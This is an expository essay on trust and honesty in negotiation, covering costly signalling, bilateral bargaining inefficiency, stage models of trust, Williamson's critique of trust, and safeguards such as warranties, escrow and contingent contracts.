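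*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), a study of states that fear each other, shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The size of the cost therefore matters less than how much it differs between the two types. For example, a firm that has told the truth loses little by opening its books to an outside accountant, while a firm that has lied can be ruined by it.

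Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory games. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, they report strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. Their work bears on a dispute in international relations over whether states must always assume the worst of each other, or whether a well-meaning state can find a signal costly enough to be believable but not too risky to send.

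In 1962, during the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version. He advised one side to announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out as announced, and invite the other side to respond without requiring it to. The first side should continue for a while even if no answer came, and keep enough strength to retaliate if the other side took advantage. No single step is dangerous, and each adds evidence that the side taking it can be trusted. If trustworthy parties would always make each concession and exploitative parties would make it only half the time, three in a row raise the estimated probability that a party is trustworthy from 0.4 to 0.57, 0.73 and then 0.84.

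That calculation assumes that a cheat decides independently each time whether to fake a concession. If the half of cheats who fake the first concession also fake the others, the later ones provide no further evidence and the estimate stays at 0.57. Repeated concessions keep raising the estimate only if each is harder to fake than the last, which is a reason to raise the stakes as well as repeat the gesture.

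The economist Joel Watson analysed a related method around 2000, in which partners who doubt each other start with small stakes and let them grow. The supplier might begin with a $1,000 order, which limits her loss, but how much she learns about the buyer depends on how quickly the orders grow. If a $10,000 order comes next, any dishonest buyer will pay for the first so that he can default on the second. She has to raise the stakes slowly to make him default early, while the orders are small.

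Starting with small orders weeds out impatient cheats. Suppose the goods are always worth 1.6 times their price to the customer. Let *k* be the price of the current order, *k*′ the price of the next, and *d* the weight he puts on the next round. Taking the goods without paying now brings him 1.6*k*, while paying now and cheating next time brings him 0.6*k* + 1.6*dk*′. He therefore cheats at once if *k*′/*k* is at most 1/(1.6*d*). If *d* is 0.5, this limit is 1.25, so orders can grow by up to 25% at a time and he will still cheat on the first one. If *d* is 0.9, the limit is about 0.7, so he cheats at once only if the next order is at least about 30% smaller.

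### When both sides hide their price

Even two people who would keep any promise may fail to make a deal, because each has a reason to hide how much the deal is worth to them. Suppose a seller would sell a used machine for anything above his cost, a buyer would pay anything up to her value, and each knows only their own figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) prove in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that under any bargaining rules, the buyer and seller will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both, unless an outsider subsidizes the trade. The theorem applies when the possible costs and values overlap and each side bargains in its own interest and can refuse to take part.

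The buyer will understate her value as long as a lower figure gets her a lower price. To remove the temptation, she must pay the same whatever she says. The right amount is the lowest figure that would still have won her the machine, which is the seller's cost. By the same argument, the seller must receive the buyer's value. If the machine is worth $80 to her and $50 to him, she pays $50 and he gets $80, so somebody else has to put in $30. An entry fee could cover that, but people who expected to gain little from the deal would then stay away.

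The best they can do depends on the odds. Suppose that cost and value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The two write down a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade halfway between. When the buyer considers raising her bid by a dollar, she weighs the extra deals this would win, each worth her value minus her bid, against 50 cents more on every deal she would have made anyway. If the seller's asks spread evenly upwards from $25, the two balance when

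value − bid = (bid − 25)/2,

so she bids two thirds of her value plus $8.33. The seller's matching calculation leads him to ask two thirds of his cost plus $25. Subtracting one from the other shows that they trade only if her value exceeds his cost by at least $25.

A buyer who values the machine at $70 therefore bids $55, and a seller whose cost is $50 asks $58.33. They make no deal, though one would have been worth $20 to them jointly.

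The loss can be calculated with a short integral. Take the $100 range as 1 and let *g* be the gap between value and cost. A positive gap of size *g* has density 1 − *g*, so the available gains average the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The players capture only the gains from gaps of 1/4 or more, which average 9/64, or 84% of the total. They miss 44% of the deals worth making, but these are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better in this case (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023, *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*).

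### Talk that beats the limit

The 84% limit still applies when the two sides can talk before they bid, if both say whatever serves them best and discount what they hear accordingly. But in an experiment on this kind of bargaining, reported in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), buyers and sellers who communicated before submitting their prices gained more than the theoretical maximum, especially when they met face to face. The researchers attribute this to "dyadic strategies", in which the pair settle on a single price that reflects what the machine is worth to each of them.

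To find a price that benefits both sides, negotiators have to tell each other something true and believe it. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication, and reported that pairs who could talk captured 98% of the possible gains. They attribute this to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one side reveals a figure and the other answers in kind. So these players do not all lie whenever lying is profitable. At least some give up money to be truthful, or see that candour will bring candour in return, and enough partners believe them for both to profit.

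This view may be less wrong in other settings. In *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012), which used the same uniform odds, players captured 73% of the gains without talk. With talk alone, they captured 81% in one version and 70% in another, both below the 84% limit. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) used an easier problem, in which the seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90. Even selfish players could in principle make every worthwhile deal. Face-to-face talk helped, partly through the same dyadic strategies, but pairs still missed some deals because a fair number of traders misstated their cost or value.

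Honest people can, in theory, make this game less efficient. Selfish players reach full efficiency only if a buyer with a value of 30 bids 30 and a low-cost seller asks 30, which leaves the buyer no profit. If some sellers naively ask their true cost of 10, the buyer does better to bid 10. She then makes 20 from each of them, and although she now misses every deal with a strategic seller, those deals gave her no profit. When Possajennikov and Saran added computer players who always told the truth, efficiency did not fall, because their human players had never settled on the fully efficient pattern. *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication* (Saran, 2012) shows that the theoretical result also changes when traders can talk before they trade. If some traders are honest, strategic ones misrepresent less while talking, since a big lie could lose them a good deal with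 an honest partner.

On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not mobile app users, attach a message to a price offer. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues compared how bargaining changed on the two platforms. They estimate that the option cut failed negotiations by 14% among users who wrote messages because of it. That supports the claim that talk helps strangers reach deals, but the figure doesn't measure honesty, since a message may also help by explaining an offer or sounding friendly.

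The evidence fits less well with the idea that each person is simply honest or exploitative. In *Trust and Truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2009), anonymous pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma and then bargained with each other with hidden values. Talking raised efficiency substantially among pairs who had both cooperated, but made no significant difference when one of them had defected. The character view predicts this, since a defection is evidence of an exploitative type and makes later statements harder to believe. But cooperators also bid more aggressively and lied more about their valuations when facing someone who had defected. A person's honesty in these games depended partly on whom they were dealing with, so a supplier who considers only a customer's character will miss the effect of how she has treated him.

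## The view that trust changes in kind as a relationship deepens

In the 1990s several management scholars argued that theories of incentives and theories of character each describe only part of a relationship. Two firms that have just met can rely on little except each other's incentives. After some years they rely on what they have learned about each other, and a few pairs come to treat each other's interests as their own. On this relational view, the buyer of the machine and a couple who have run a shop together for thirty years base their trust on different things.

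The view also differs from Harsanyi's game theory of types, in which a player has a type from the start and the other player can only learn what it is. Relational theorists think that dealing with someone can also change them. A customer who would have cheated a stranger may, after ten years of dealing with one supplier, no longer consider cheating that supplier.

Lewicki and Bunker took their definition of trust from Boon and Holmes, two psychologists who studied intimate relationships. It describes trust as "confident positive expectations about another's motives with respect to oneself" in situations of risk. On this view, how much a person trusts depends on her general readiness to trust, the situation, and the history of the relationship. Lewicki and Bunker concentrated on the history.

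### Deterrence, knowledge and identification

In "Business on a Handshake" (1992), Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin wrote about business relationships rather than laboratory games. They accepted Deutsch's definition of trust and identified three bases on which one party trusts another.

Deterrence-based trust rests on the threat that a party who breaks trust will lose the relationship or face retaliation. The trusting party mainly wants to avoid harm, so Lewicki and colleagues read the theory as saying that trust begins below zero. Deterrence grows stronger when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, when their deals are linked, and when a breach could damage a party's reputation, as Dasgupta and Kreps would expect.

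Knowledge-based trust rests on understanding the other party well enough to predict what they will do. It grows through regular communication and what Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin call "courtship", in which each side finds out how reliable the other is and whether the two suit each other. They warn that it is dangerous to let a partner learn about you before you can deter him from using what he learns against you. The buyer of the machine made this mistake when she told a seller she had just met about her idle production line.

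Identification-based trust exists when one party has fully taken on the other's preferences. It develops as the two set joint goals, make products together, adopt a common name, work near each other and come to share values. "Business on a Handshake" is unclear about how the bases of trust are related, since some passages describe them as separate and able to occur in any combination, while others describe them as following one another.

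### A sequence of stages

Lewicki and Bunker, in chapters published in 1995 and 1996, argued that the types of trust develop in sequence. They renamed deterrence-based trust "calculus-based trust" because people who have just met weigh what they could gain as well as what they could lose. A buyer may keep her word to a supplier both because he could sue her and because his prices are good. In their model, every relationship begins with calculus-based trust, which starts at zero, or slightly higher if first impressions are favourable. Many relationships go on to develop knowledge-based trust, and a few of those go on to develop identification-based trust.

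Repeated and varied contact moves a relationship from trust based on calculation to trust based on knowledge. This can happen almost by accident, as when a parent greets the same child care attendant every morning and gradually learns about her family. It can also happen quickly, as it would for two people stuck in a lift together for a few hours. Variety matters because people behave differently under different pressures. A supplier learns how a customer pays from his payments, but has to go through something like a product recall with him to learn how he behaves when somebody has to take the blame.

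For trust based on knowledge to become trust based on identification, the parties have to use what they know to build something in common, and strong feeling has to develop between them. Time alone is not enough. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues described a cycle that can deepen trust. Someone who depends on a relationship becomes committed to it, and so makes allowances and sacrifices for the other person. The other person notices, trusts more, and becomes willing to depend on the relationship in turn. Their data supported each of these links but came from close personal relationships, and a supplier and customer may not follow the same course.

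Lewicki and Bunker describe each move to a deeper kind of trust as a change in how the parties see each other. When trust is based on calculation, the parties focus on their differences and on signs of danger. Once they know each other, they focus on what they have in common. When they identify with each other, they try to strengthen their shared identity without losing their own.

Most relationships stop well before that, and many never get past trust based on calculation. Often the parties need nothing more, as when a customer wants clean clothes at a fair price from a dry cleaner, or someone buys one machine from a firm she will never deal with again. Sometimes outside rules reduce the need for deeper trust, as with a stockbroker whose conduct the law closely regulates. In other cases the parties have learned enough about each other to know that they don't want to go further. Stopping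 is a failure only when it happens because one party has broken the other's trust.

The middle stage of the sequence is the weakest. Lewicki and Bunker hold that predictability increases trust even when the person is "predictably untrustworthy", such as someone who promises to meet you at seven but always arrives at half past. Mayer and colleagues argue the opposite, using the example of a boss who predictably punishes people for bringing bad news, and they seem to be right. Knowing that a friend is always late lets you plan around him, but it doesn't make you more willing to rely on him when you have a train to catch.

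In the 1990s, little evidence supported the sequence. Lewicki recalls in *Trust dynamics and repair* that he and Bunker worked much of it out on whiteboards and flip charts, drawing on their own relationships and the little literature that existed. He calls the approach "very intuitive". They first compared trust to the children's game Chutes and Ladders, in which players climb slowly and slide down fast, but stopped applying the comparison to long-term relationships because these were too complicated for it.

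### One supplier and one customer over six years

The supplier whose shipments cost her $6,000 can illustrate the stages. She still charges $10,000 for goods worth $16,000 to her customer, who now orders every month.

In the first year, the buyer and the supplier trust each other by calculation. He pays a $4,000 deposit on each order and the balance after delivery. She risks the $2,000 of her costs that the deposit does not cover, and he risks the deposit. If he kept the goods and withheld the balance, he would lose later orders that bring him $6,000 each, so she expects him to pay. If she heard he was about to close his business, she would want the whole price in advance.

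By the third year she has filled about thirty orders for him. She has met his bookkeeper and knows that he pays late every January, when his own customers are slow, and catches up by March. She has dropped the deposit and lets two shipments go unpaid at a time, so she risks $12,000. He shows her his sales forecasts so that she can plan her production. She could use them to work out what the goods are worth to him and raise her price by up to $6,000 a shipment, which would cost him $72,000 a year.

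Her knowledge also changes what she infers from his conduct. When he was a stranger, a late payment would have cut her estimate of the probability that he was honest from 0.4 to 0.1. Now a late payment in January would barely change her estimate, since he would pay late then whatever his intentions, but one in June would worry her more than it would from a stranger.

In the sixth year they launch a product together under a joint name. Her sales staff negotiate with retailers on behalf of both firms, so he risks his standing with every shop that stocks his products. She spends $150,000 on a production line that can make nothing else. At a profit of $4,000 a month, she needs more than three years to earn this back. Once she has built the line, he could demand a lower price, knowing that she would do better to accept anything above $6,000 than to let it stand idle. If she considered only his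 incentives, she would be foolish to build it without a long contract. She builds it without one because she believes he would no more take advantage of her than harm his own firm.

### How much one party must care about the other

This customer used to maximise his own outcome and now tries to maximise the joint one. The psychologist Harold Kelley called this kind of change a transformation of motivation. The sale of the machine shows how far the change has to go before it matters.

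Suppose the seller of the machine counts each of the buyer's points as worth *w* of his own. If she is candid, misleading her gives him 90 points and her 40, which he values at 90 + 40*w*. Candour gives them 80 each, which he values at 80 + 80*w*. He prefers candour when

80 + 80*w* > 90 + 40*w*, or *w* > 0.25.

If she misleads him, he compares 40 + 90*w* for candour with 50 + 50*w* for misleading her in return, and candour is again better when *w* is above 0.25. So if each party gives the other's interests more than a quarter of the weight of their own, each does better by being candid whatever the other does, and the dilemma of honesty disappears.

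It takes more goodwill to stop someone from squeezing a partner. The seller of the machine gained 10 points by misleading the buyer, who lost 40, so a little goodwill would be enough to deter him. A customer who beats the supplier's price down by $1,000 gains exactly what she loses, so he will be tempted to do it at any *w* below 1. Moderate goodwill therefore protects the gains that two parties make together, but not the share of a party who has put herself in the other's power. Without a contract or some other incentive, the supplier is safe only with a customer who values her money as much as his own. Few people feel that way about a business partner, which may be one reason so few business relationships reach the last stage.

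An economist could reply that *w* is just one more term in the customer's payoff, and that the supplier is still judging what the customer stands to gain or lose. The same inequality does cover both cases, but it doesn't explain where *w* comes from. If *w* grows because the supplier extended the customer credit in a bad winter, then she produced part of his trustworthiness by trusting him, and a theory that takes his preferences as given will not explain why she should have trusted him.

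### Overlapping forms

Rousseau and her colleagues offered a simpler model in their 1998 article, which introduced a special issue of a management journal. They wanted a framework that would fit all the contributions, so they did not attempt a complete theory of how trust develops. Their diagram shows two forms, calculus-based trust and relational trust. Both are present throughout a relationship, but relational trust makes up a growing share over time.

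Rousseau and her colleagues rejected deterrence as a form of trust. In their view, a party who relies on penalties is controlling the other party, and she needs trust when she cannot control them. Their calculus-based trust can rest on credible information about the other's intentions or competence, such as a good reference, as well as on the other's incentives to behave well. Relational trust develops within the relationship as the other party proves reliable, the trustor comes to expect good things of them, and the two become attached through frequent contact. Rousseau and her colleagues grouped this attachment with identification, although a person can be fond of a business partner without sharing any of his aims. They also named institution-based trust, meaning the laws and fair procedures that make it easier for either form to develop.

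If the supplier's customer announces in the sixth year that he will retire in twelve months, the stage model, taken literally, implies that her trust should hold, because she stopped relying on his incentives long ago. If the two forms of trust overlap, her trust should fall by whatever part of it still depended on future orders. She might go on sharing her costs with him but ask for a guarantee on the production line. That seems closer to how sensible people behave, even with friends. But by 2006 nobody had developed a specific measure of either form as Rousseau and her colleagues defined it, so the proportions in their diagram were not based on measurements.

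### Trusting and distrusting the same person

In 1998, Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies argued that distrust is distinct from a lack of trust. They defined distrust as a confident expectation that the other party will behave badly. Someone with little trust is hesitant and unsure, while someone with a lot of distrust is afraid and watchful. A person can strongly trust and strongly distrust the same party, because most relationships cover several matters. A husband may trust his wife with the children but not with the sports car.

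Lewicki and colleagues repeat an example of a farmer who leaves vegetables on an unattended stand. He relies on passers-by to pay, but he locks the cash box, bolts it to the stand and puts out only a few vegetables. According to a 1993 field study, Italian journalists cultivate the politicians who give them information but check what they are told before printing it. Standard questionnaires work badly for people who rely on others while also taking precautions. One of them counts a plan to monitor the other side's compliance as a sign of low trust, so the farmer would get a lower trust score for bolting down the cash box.

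Lewicki recalls that one of the journal's reviewers thought the idea's basic premise was wrong, and that no data existed at the time to settle the matter. A 2017 study of twins by Martin Reimann, Oliver Schilke and Karen Cook later suggested that people partly inherit a disposition to trust, while shared upbringing better explains a disposition to distrust. If the two have different causes, they are unlikely to be opposite ends of one scale. But the study concerned general dispositions, and a negotiator's trust in a particular seller may work differently.

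### Advice for negotiators

Lewicki and Maura Stevenson turned these ideas into advice in "Trust Development in Negotiation: Proposed Actions and a Research Agenda" (1997). The paper won the International Association of Conflict Management's award for best theoretical paper, according to Lewicki's CV at the Fisher College of Business. They also wrote questionnaire items for calculus-, knowledge- and identification-based trust, with mixed results for knowledge-based trust. Lewicki repeated his advice in a 2007 chapter, "Trust and Distrust", which Cho summarises in *The Thrust of Trust* (2013). By 2007 he had reduced the forms of trust to two and added two matching forms of distrust, so the actions he recommended then may differ in detail from those in the 1997 paper.

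| Form | What it rests on | What a negotiator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus-based trust | Consistent, predictable behaviour, with a penalty for breaking faith | Show competence, behave consistently, point out the benefits of mutual trust, be credible, show concern, build a good reputation, share control |
| Identification-based trust | Understanding and sharing the other's interests and values | Develop similar interests and goals, act as the other party does, find common values and talk about them |
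| Calculus-based distrust | A judgement that the risks of trusting outweigh the benefits | Avoid the other party, or set limits on how far she depends on them |
| Identification-based distrust | Clashing values or goals, and dislike | Talk to find common ground, or else keep contact and dependence to a minimum |

Calculation can explain why some of these actions build trust. A party who shares control gives up some of his power to do harm, which reduces the other party's possible loss and so lowers her threshold for trusting, as a deposit does. Consistent behaviour and a good reputation work through the incentives and updating described earlier. Showing concern is harder to explain this way, since it matters mainly to someone who is judging the other party's goodwill.

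The advice on identification is more doubtful. Finding shared interests, or acting like the other party, takes almost no effort, and a swindler would do it at least as readily as an honest seller, so it tells the buyer no more than a bare promise would. Lewicki could answer that these actions are meant to create a bond and need not prove anything about character. That may be true of two people who have years to form one. But in a single afternoon's bargaining, a buyer should probably be a little more careful if she finds that she has a lot in common with the seller.

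A moderate amount of distrust is useful in this scheme. It helps negotiators set boundaries and prevents the bad decisions that close-knit groups make when nobody will object. To keep distrust moderate, Lewicki suggests formal agreements, monitoring, neutral third parties and contracts. But monitoring can make supervisors less trusting, because those who are always watching never see what people do when they are free to cheat. Lloyd Strickland reported in 1958 that supervisors who watched some subordinates closely came to trust them less than others who had been equally trustworthy.

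Lewicki advises some caution even in the best relationships. When one party trusts completely and has no distrust, a betrayal is a shock and a humiliation, because the victim sees how naive he has been. Lewicki recommends that people in close relationships keep revising their judgement of each other and talk about small changes before these changes get worse.

### What researchers still had to find out in 2006

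Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie ended their 2006 review with four questions for future research. The first, which features define trust, was closest to being answered, since most scholars by then accepted some combination of confident expectations and willingness to be vulnerable.

Their second question concerned the measurement of trust, which was poor across the field. Many researchers defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable but measured only whether people thought well of the other party. Bill McEvily and Marco Tortoriello had surveyed the literature and counted 119 measures of trust, of which researchers had used only 11 in more than one study. Of the measures suited to organisations, they considered five well validated. When nearly every study uses its own measure, two results may disagree because the measures differ.

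The review also considered how to study trust as it changes. Most studies measured trust once, and laboratory studies that followed it over time were short and usually involved market transactions. If trust based on calculation does turn into trust based on identification, that will not happen between strangers in an hour-long game. The review therefore recommended diaries, interviews and case studies, along with repeated surveys of working relationships, spaced far enough apart for trust to have changed. It left open the question of where trust starts. Theories ranged from initial distrust to surprisingly high trust among strangers.

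A 2004 study of self-managing teams by Claus Langfred suggested that more trust is not always better, contrary to what most of the literature had assumed. Members who trusted each other highly were reluctant to check each other's work, and when they also worked very independently, the team performed worse. A moderate level of trust may be best, as seems to be the case for conflict within groups. The best level may also depend on the relationship, in which case a level that would be reckless with a stockbroker could be too low for a marriage.

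### From three forms to two

In 2017 Lewicki said that he no longer treated knowledge-based trust as a separate form. It had been the hardest form to measure, and he had come to think of knowledge as a feature of the relationship. How well one person can predict another affects how much she trusts him, but predicting someone is different from trusting him. This removes the difficulty about the friend who is always late. Questionnaire results had not clearly supported the change. In studies that Lewicki and two colleagues reported in 2006, the questions about calculus-based trust were the ones that failed to form a coherent measure.

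Lewicki also changed his mind about the order in which the forms of trust develop. When his interviewer, Nicole Gillespie, suggested that relationships lie on a line from calculus-based trust to identification-based trust, he disagreed and described the two forms as "yes/and", present together from the start. Someone may immediately trust a stranger of the same nationality or profession. Even after decades of marriage, some trust is still about particular tasks. Lewicki trusts his wife with their children but not to tidy his study, where she might throw out a research paper.

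This brings him close to Rousseau and her colleagues, whose diagram he now calls a simpler way to represent the forms. But in the stage model, identification came after years of calculation and learning, so a person had good reason to rely on it. If people can identify with each other at first sight, a negotiator may trust a seller deeply knowing only that they went to the same school, and a dishonest seller can find out where she went and claim to have gone there too.

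Lewicki gave the example of American politics, where he said many people decide whether a speaker is on their side and judge from that whether he is telling the truth. He thinks researchers have neglected identification-based trust and need to define it more precisely. He also wants them to follow pairs of people through turning points in their relationship, such as when a negotiator lies, breaks a promise or asks for more than he deserves. He recommends doing this with long-running panels that alternate surveys with interviews, and with comparison groups in which researchers do not intervene.

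## The view that good agreements need little trust

The buyer of the machine could also arrange the deal so that the seller's character hardly matters. If an engineer inspects the machine and a bank holds her money until delivery, she can buy from someone she knows nothing about. Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, argues that business generally works like this. People take calculated risks and protect themselves with safeguards, and he thinks calling this "trust" only causes confusion.

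### Price, hazard and safeguard

In a companion article, *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993), Williamson starts from opportunism, which he defines as pursuing one's own interests "with guile". Opportunistic people may lie, break promises, or keep to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit. He claims only that a determined minority will do this and that the honest majority needs protection from them. If everyone kept their promises, firms could replace complicated contracts with a single clause promising to tell each other everything relevant and to cooperate whenever something unexpected happened.

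He describes every deal by its price, its hazard and its safeguard, which the parties settle together. Suppose competition forces the supplier whose goods cost her $6,000 to charge a price that only just covers her costs on average. A customer who pays cash on delivery pays $6,000. If she gives credit to strangers and one in five disappears without paying, she has to charge $7,500. If a customer buys a bank guarantee for $200 that cuts her risk of going unpaid to 4%, she can charge him $6,250. An honest customer then pays $6,450 in all, which is $1,050 less than he would pay on credit without the guarantee.

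Other scholars might call the second deal low-trust and the third high-trust. Williamson prefers to say that the third customer has made a "credible commitment", since the price already reflects the risk. He adds that a good contract sometimes allows for a breach. If the supplier's costs jump to $18,000 for goods worth $16,000 to the customer, she can cancel and pay him everything he would have gained from the goods. This leaves him no worse off and her $2,000 better off than if she had delivered. The idea of an efficient breach sounds odd when applied to trust, though people easily accept it for contracts.

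Williamson's best-known example is a loan that the sociologist James Coleman had used to illustrate trust. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. He telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, and a manager agreed to lend him the money without a contract or paperwork. Coleman explained the decision as a bet worth making when the odds of repayment are high enough, the same threshold rule the supplier uses. Williamson concluded that Hambros lent the money because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of future business with him. He thought that calling this trust added nothing to the explanation.

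Williamson kept the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers. *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) lists the three features by which he recognised this personal trust: the parties don't monitor each other, they are inclined to excuse each other's failures, and they treat the relationship as all or nothing. Williamson kept the word out of business partly for a practical reason. Cynics know that a friendly supplier may still cheat, so loose talk of trust deceives only "the innocents".

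### How much of the dispute is about words

The article started a long debate. When Möllering introduced a journal issue on it in 2014, he included a citation analysis of 432 articles. In that issue, Cohen accepts that "trust" is redundant if it means only a favourable estimate of the odds or a willingness to take a risk, and he thinks this objection also applies to Mayer and colleagues' definition. But he separates what trust is from why people trust. In his view, the supplier trusts a customer when she relies on his commitment to pay, and the customer betrays her if he breaks it. She may decide to rely on it after checking his payment record and working out her profit. Her reasons are then calculative, but she is still relying on his word. If she demands a bank guarantee, she trusts him less, because she is relying partly on the bank.

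The philosopher Katherine Hawley similarly distinguishes reliance from trust, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Someone may rely on a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work and gives away the leftovers, but this isn't trust, because the colleague has never committed to feeding anyone.

James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, agrees that a complete set of safeguards leaves no room for betrayal, and so no room for trust. But he distinguishes risk from uncertainty, in which it is hard to identify what might go wrong. Under uncertainty, no safeguard can fully protect the supplier, so she must rely partly on the customer's moral disposition, however carefully she has calculated.

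Much of this dispute is about words. Everyone agrees that the manager at Hambros lent £200,000 without a contract and had good business reasons to do so. He trusted the shipowner if trust means willingness to be vulnerable, but probably not if it means the feeling between close friends. More facts about the loan would not settle which definition to use. Cohen himself says that an observer could not tell trust, as he defines it, from a bet, because the difference lies in what the lender is relying on. The legal scholar Richard Craswell, quoted by Karpik, concluded that if people always act as a calculating person would, the calculative theory is simpler and their state of mind can be ignored.

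But a lender who relies on a promise may sometimes act differently from one who is betting on future business. If the shipowner announces his retirement, only the lender who relies on the promise still has a reason to expect repayment. The loan is also an odd example for Williamson's theory about safeguards, because it had none. Cohen points out that Williamson never calculated the bank's expected return, so he showed only that calculation could explain the loan.

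It is still unclear whether a commitment changes behaviour when no penalty backs it. The experiments on lying suggest that it sometimes does, so a negotiator who looks only at hazards and safeguards will miss useful evidence. It is also unclear how many of the risks in an ordinary deal safeguards can cover, which depends on how the safeguards work.

### Making honesty safe

The simplest safeguard is to check a claim before acting on it. Checking everything is expensive, but Cramton and Dees show that occasional checks can be enough if the penalty for lying is large. Suppose a dealer gains $2,000 by overstating a machine's condition and pays $20,000 if an inspector catches him. If the buyer has one machine in ten inspected, his average penalty for lying equals his gain, and at any higher rate he does better by being honest. At $500 an inspection, the checks cost the buyer about $50 a machine.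 The penalty won't deter a dealer who doesn't have $20,000 to lose.

The buyer can't check some claims in advance, such as how long a machine will last. A warranty makes the seller pay if the claim is false. Suppose a major repair costs $10,000, and 2% of sound machines need one in their first year, compared with 30% of worn-out machines. A one-year warranty then costs the seller an average of $200 for a sound machine and $3,000 for a worn-out one. If buyers will pay $1,000 more for a machine with a warranty, only the seller of a sound machine profits by offering one.

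A warranty can also back a promise about future conduct. Cramton and Dees give the example of a firm that makes its snow-clearing service free for a year if it ever fails to clear the driveway by seven in the morning. But a warranty is itself a promise, and a manufacturer who secretly plans to close down can offer a generous one. Customers can cheat too, for instance by using a product for a month and then claiming their money back.

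A bond makes a promise more credible because the person making it puts something of value at risk. The holder of ordinary collateral may be tempted to claim falsely that the other party has defaulted, so that she can keep it. A hostage reduces this temptation because it is valuable to the giver but not to the holder. For example, a borrower might leave a family portrait that nobody else would want.

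Escrow protects both sides by having a third party hold the money until the goods arrive. With only a promise of $10,000, the supplier needed at least a 60% chance of payment before she would ship. If the customer first puts the $10,000 in escrow, the worst he can do is reject the goods, which would cost her perhaps $300 in freight. She can then ship if she thinks there is more than a 7% chance that he will accept them. He is safer too, because she can't take his money and send nothing.

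People who will deal only once can also hire someone who has a reputation to protect. A firm selling shares to strangers hires an auditor, whose business would suffer if he approved false accounts. Cramton and Dees warn that the intermediary's own incentives matter. A divorce lawyer may be well placed to settle a couple's quarrel reasonably, but if she charges by the hour, she earns more the longer it lasts.

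### Betting on a disputed forecast

Some disagreements are about the future, and neither side can prove its forecast. A contingent contract, whose terms depend on what happens later, lets each side back its own forecast.

Suppose a used machine is worth $130,000 to a buyer if it runs for a year without a major breakdown, and $80,000 if it doesn't. The seller says there is a 90% chance that it will. The buyer thinks the chance is 50%, which makes the machine worth $105,000 to her on average. The seller has another offer of $110,000, so no fixed price suits them both.

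Without either accepting the other's forecast, they could agree that she pays $122,000 if the machine runs all year and $82,000 if it doesn't. By his forecast, the seller expects to receive $118,000, which is $8,000 more than his other offer. By her forecast, the buyer has an even chance of gaining $8,000 or losing $2,000, so she expects to gain $3,000.

The contract also tests the seller's sincerity. If he thinks the machine has a chance *q* of running all year, he expects 82,000 + 40,000*q* dollars, which is more than the other offer of $110,000 only if *q* is above 0.7. If he privately agrees with the buyer that the chance is 50%, he will turn the bet down, and his refusal gives her reason to doubt his claims about the machine. But if he sincerely believes the chance is above 70% and the buyer's estimate is right, he will accept and lose $8,000 on average compared with the other offer.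 She gains only $3,000 on average, so together they would have done better if he had taken the other offer. The two sides can't both be right about the odds, so the gain they expect may not be real. In the trade of price for delivery, by contrast, both sides do gain.

The size of the bet matters because the buyer looks after the machine. A breakdown reduces the machine's value to her by $50,000, so if the price also fell by $50,000, she would have no reason to maintain it. If the price falls by only $40,000, a breakdown still costs her $10,000. Both sides also need to agree in advance on what counts as a major breakdown.

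In 1990, New York's municipal unions doubted the city's claim that it was short of money. Cramton and Dees note that the two sides could have tied wages to the city's financial performance. If the city was telling the truth, promising higher pay in good years would have cost it little.

### Offers that reveal priorities

These devices protect people against false claims and broken promises, but a wary buyer also has to find out what the seller wants. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, studied a way to do this without asking. The negotiators exchange offers that cover several issues at once, and each infers the other's priorities from their concessions.

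In the original sale of the machine, each $1,000 on the price was worth 1 point to the buyer and 4 to the seller. Each week of delivery time was worth 10 points to the buyer and 2.5 to the seller. Suppose that each gives up 10 points at a time, on the issue where this moves the offer furthest. The buyer then offers to pay $10,000 more, and the seller offers to deliver four weeks sooner.

| Round | Buyer offers | Seller offers | Points each would get from their own offer |
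|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000, two weeks | $120,000, ten weeks | 100 |
| 2 | $110,000, two weeks | $120,000, six weeks | 90 |
| 3 | $120,000, two weeks | $120,000, two weeks | 80 |

The two sides reach the best joint agreement without stating their priorities, and they could do so without working out why it suited them both. If they had settled the price first and then the delivery date, they would probably have split the difference both times and scored 50 points each. Offers on one issue at a time show how much money each side wants, but not whether it would rather have the money or the time.

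Multi-issue offers reduce the risk of exploitation but don't remove it. After the second round, an alert seller can see that the buyer cares about delivery, and he may stop conceding on it. But she has not told him how much the delay costs her, and if he stops conceding, she can stop raising her price.

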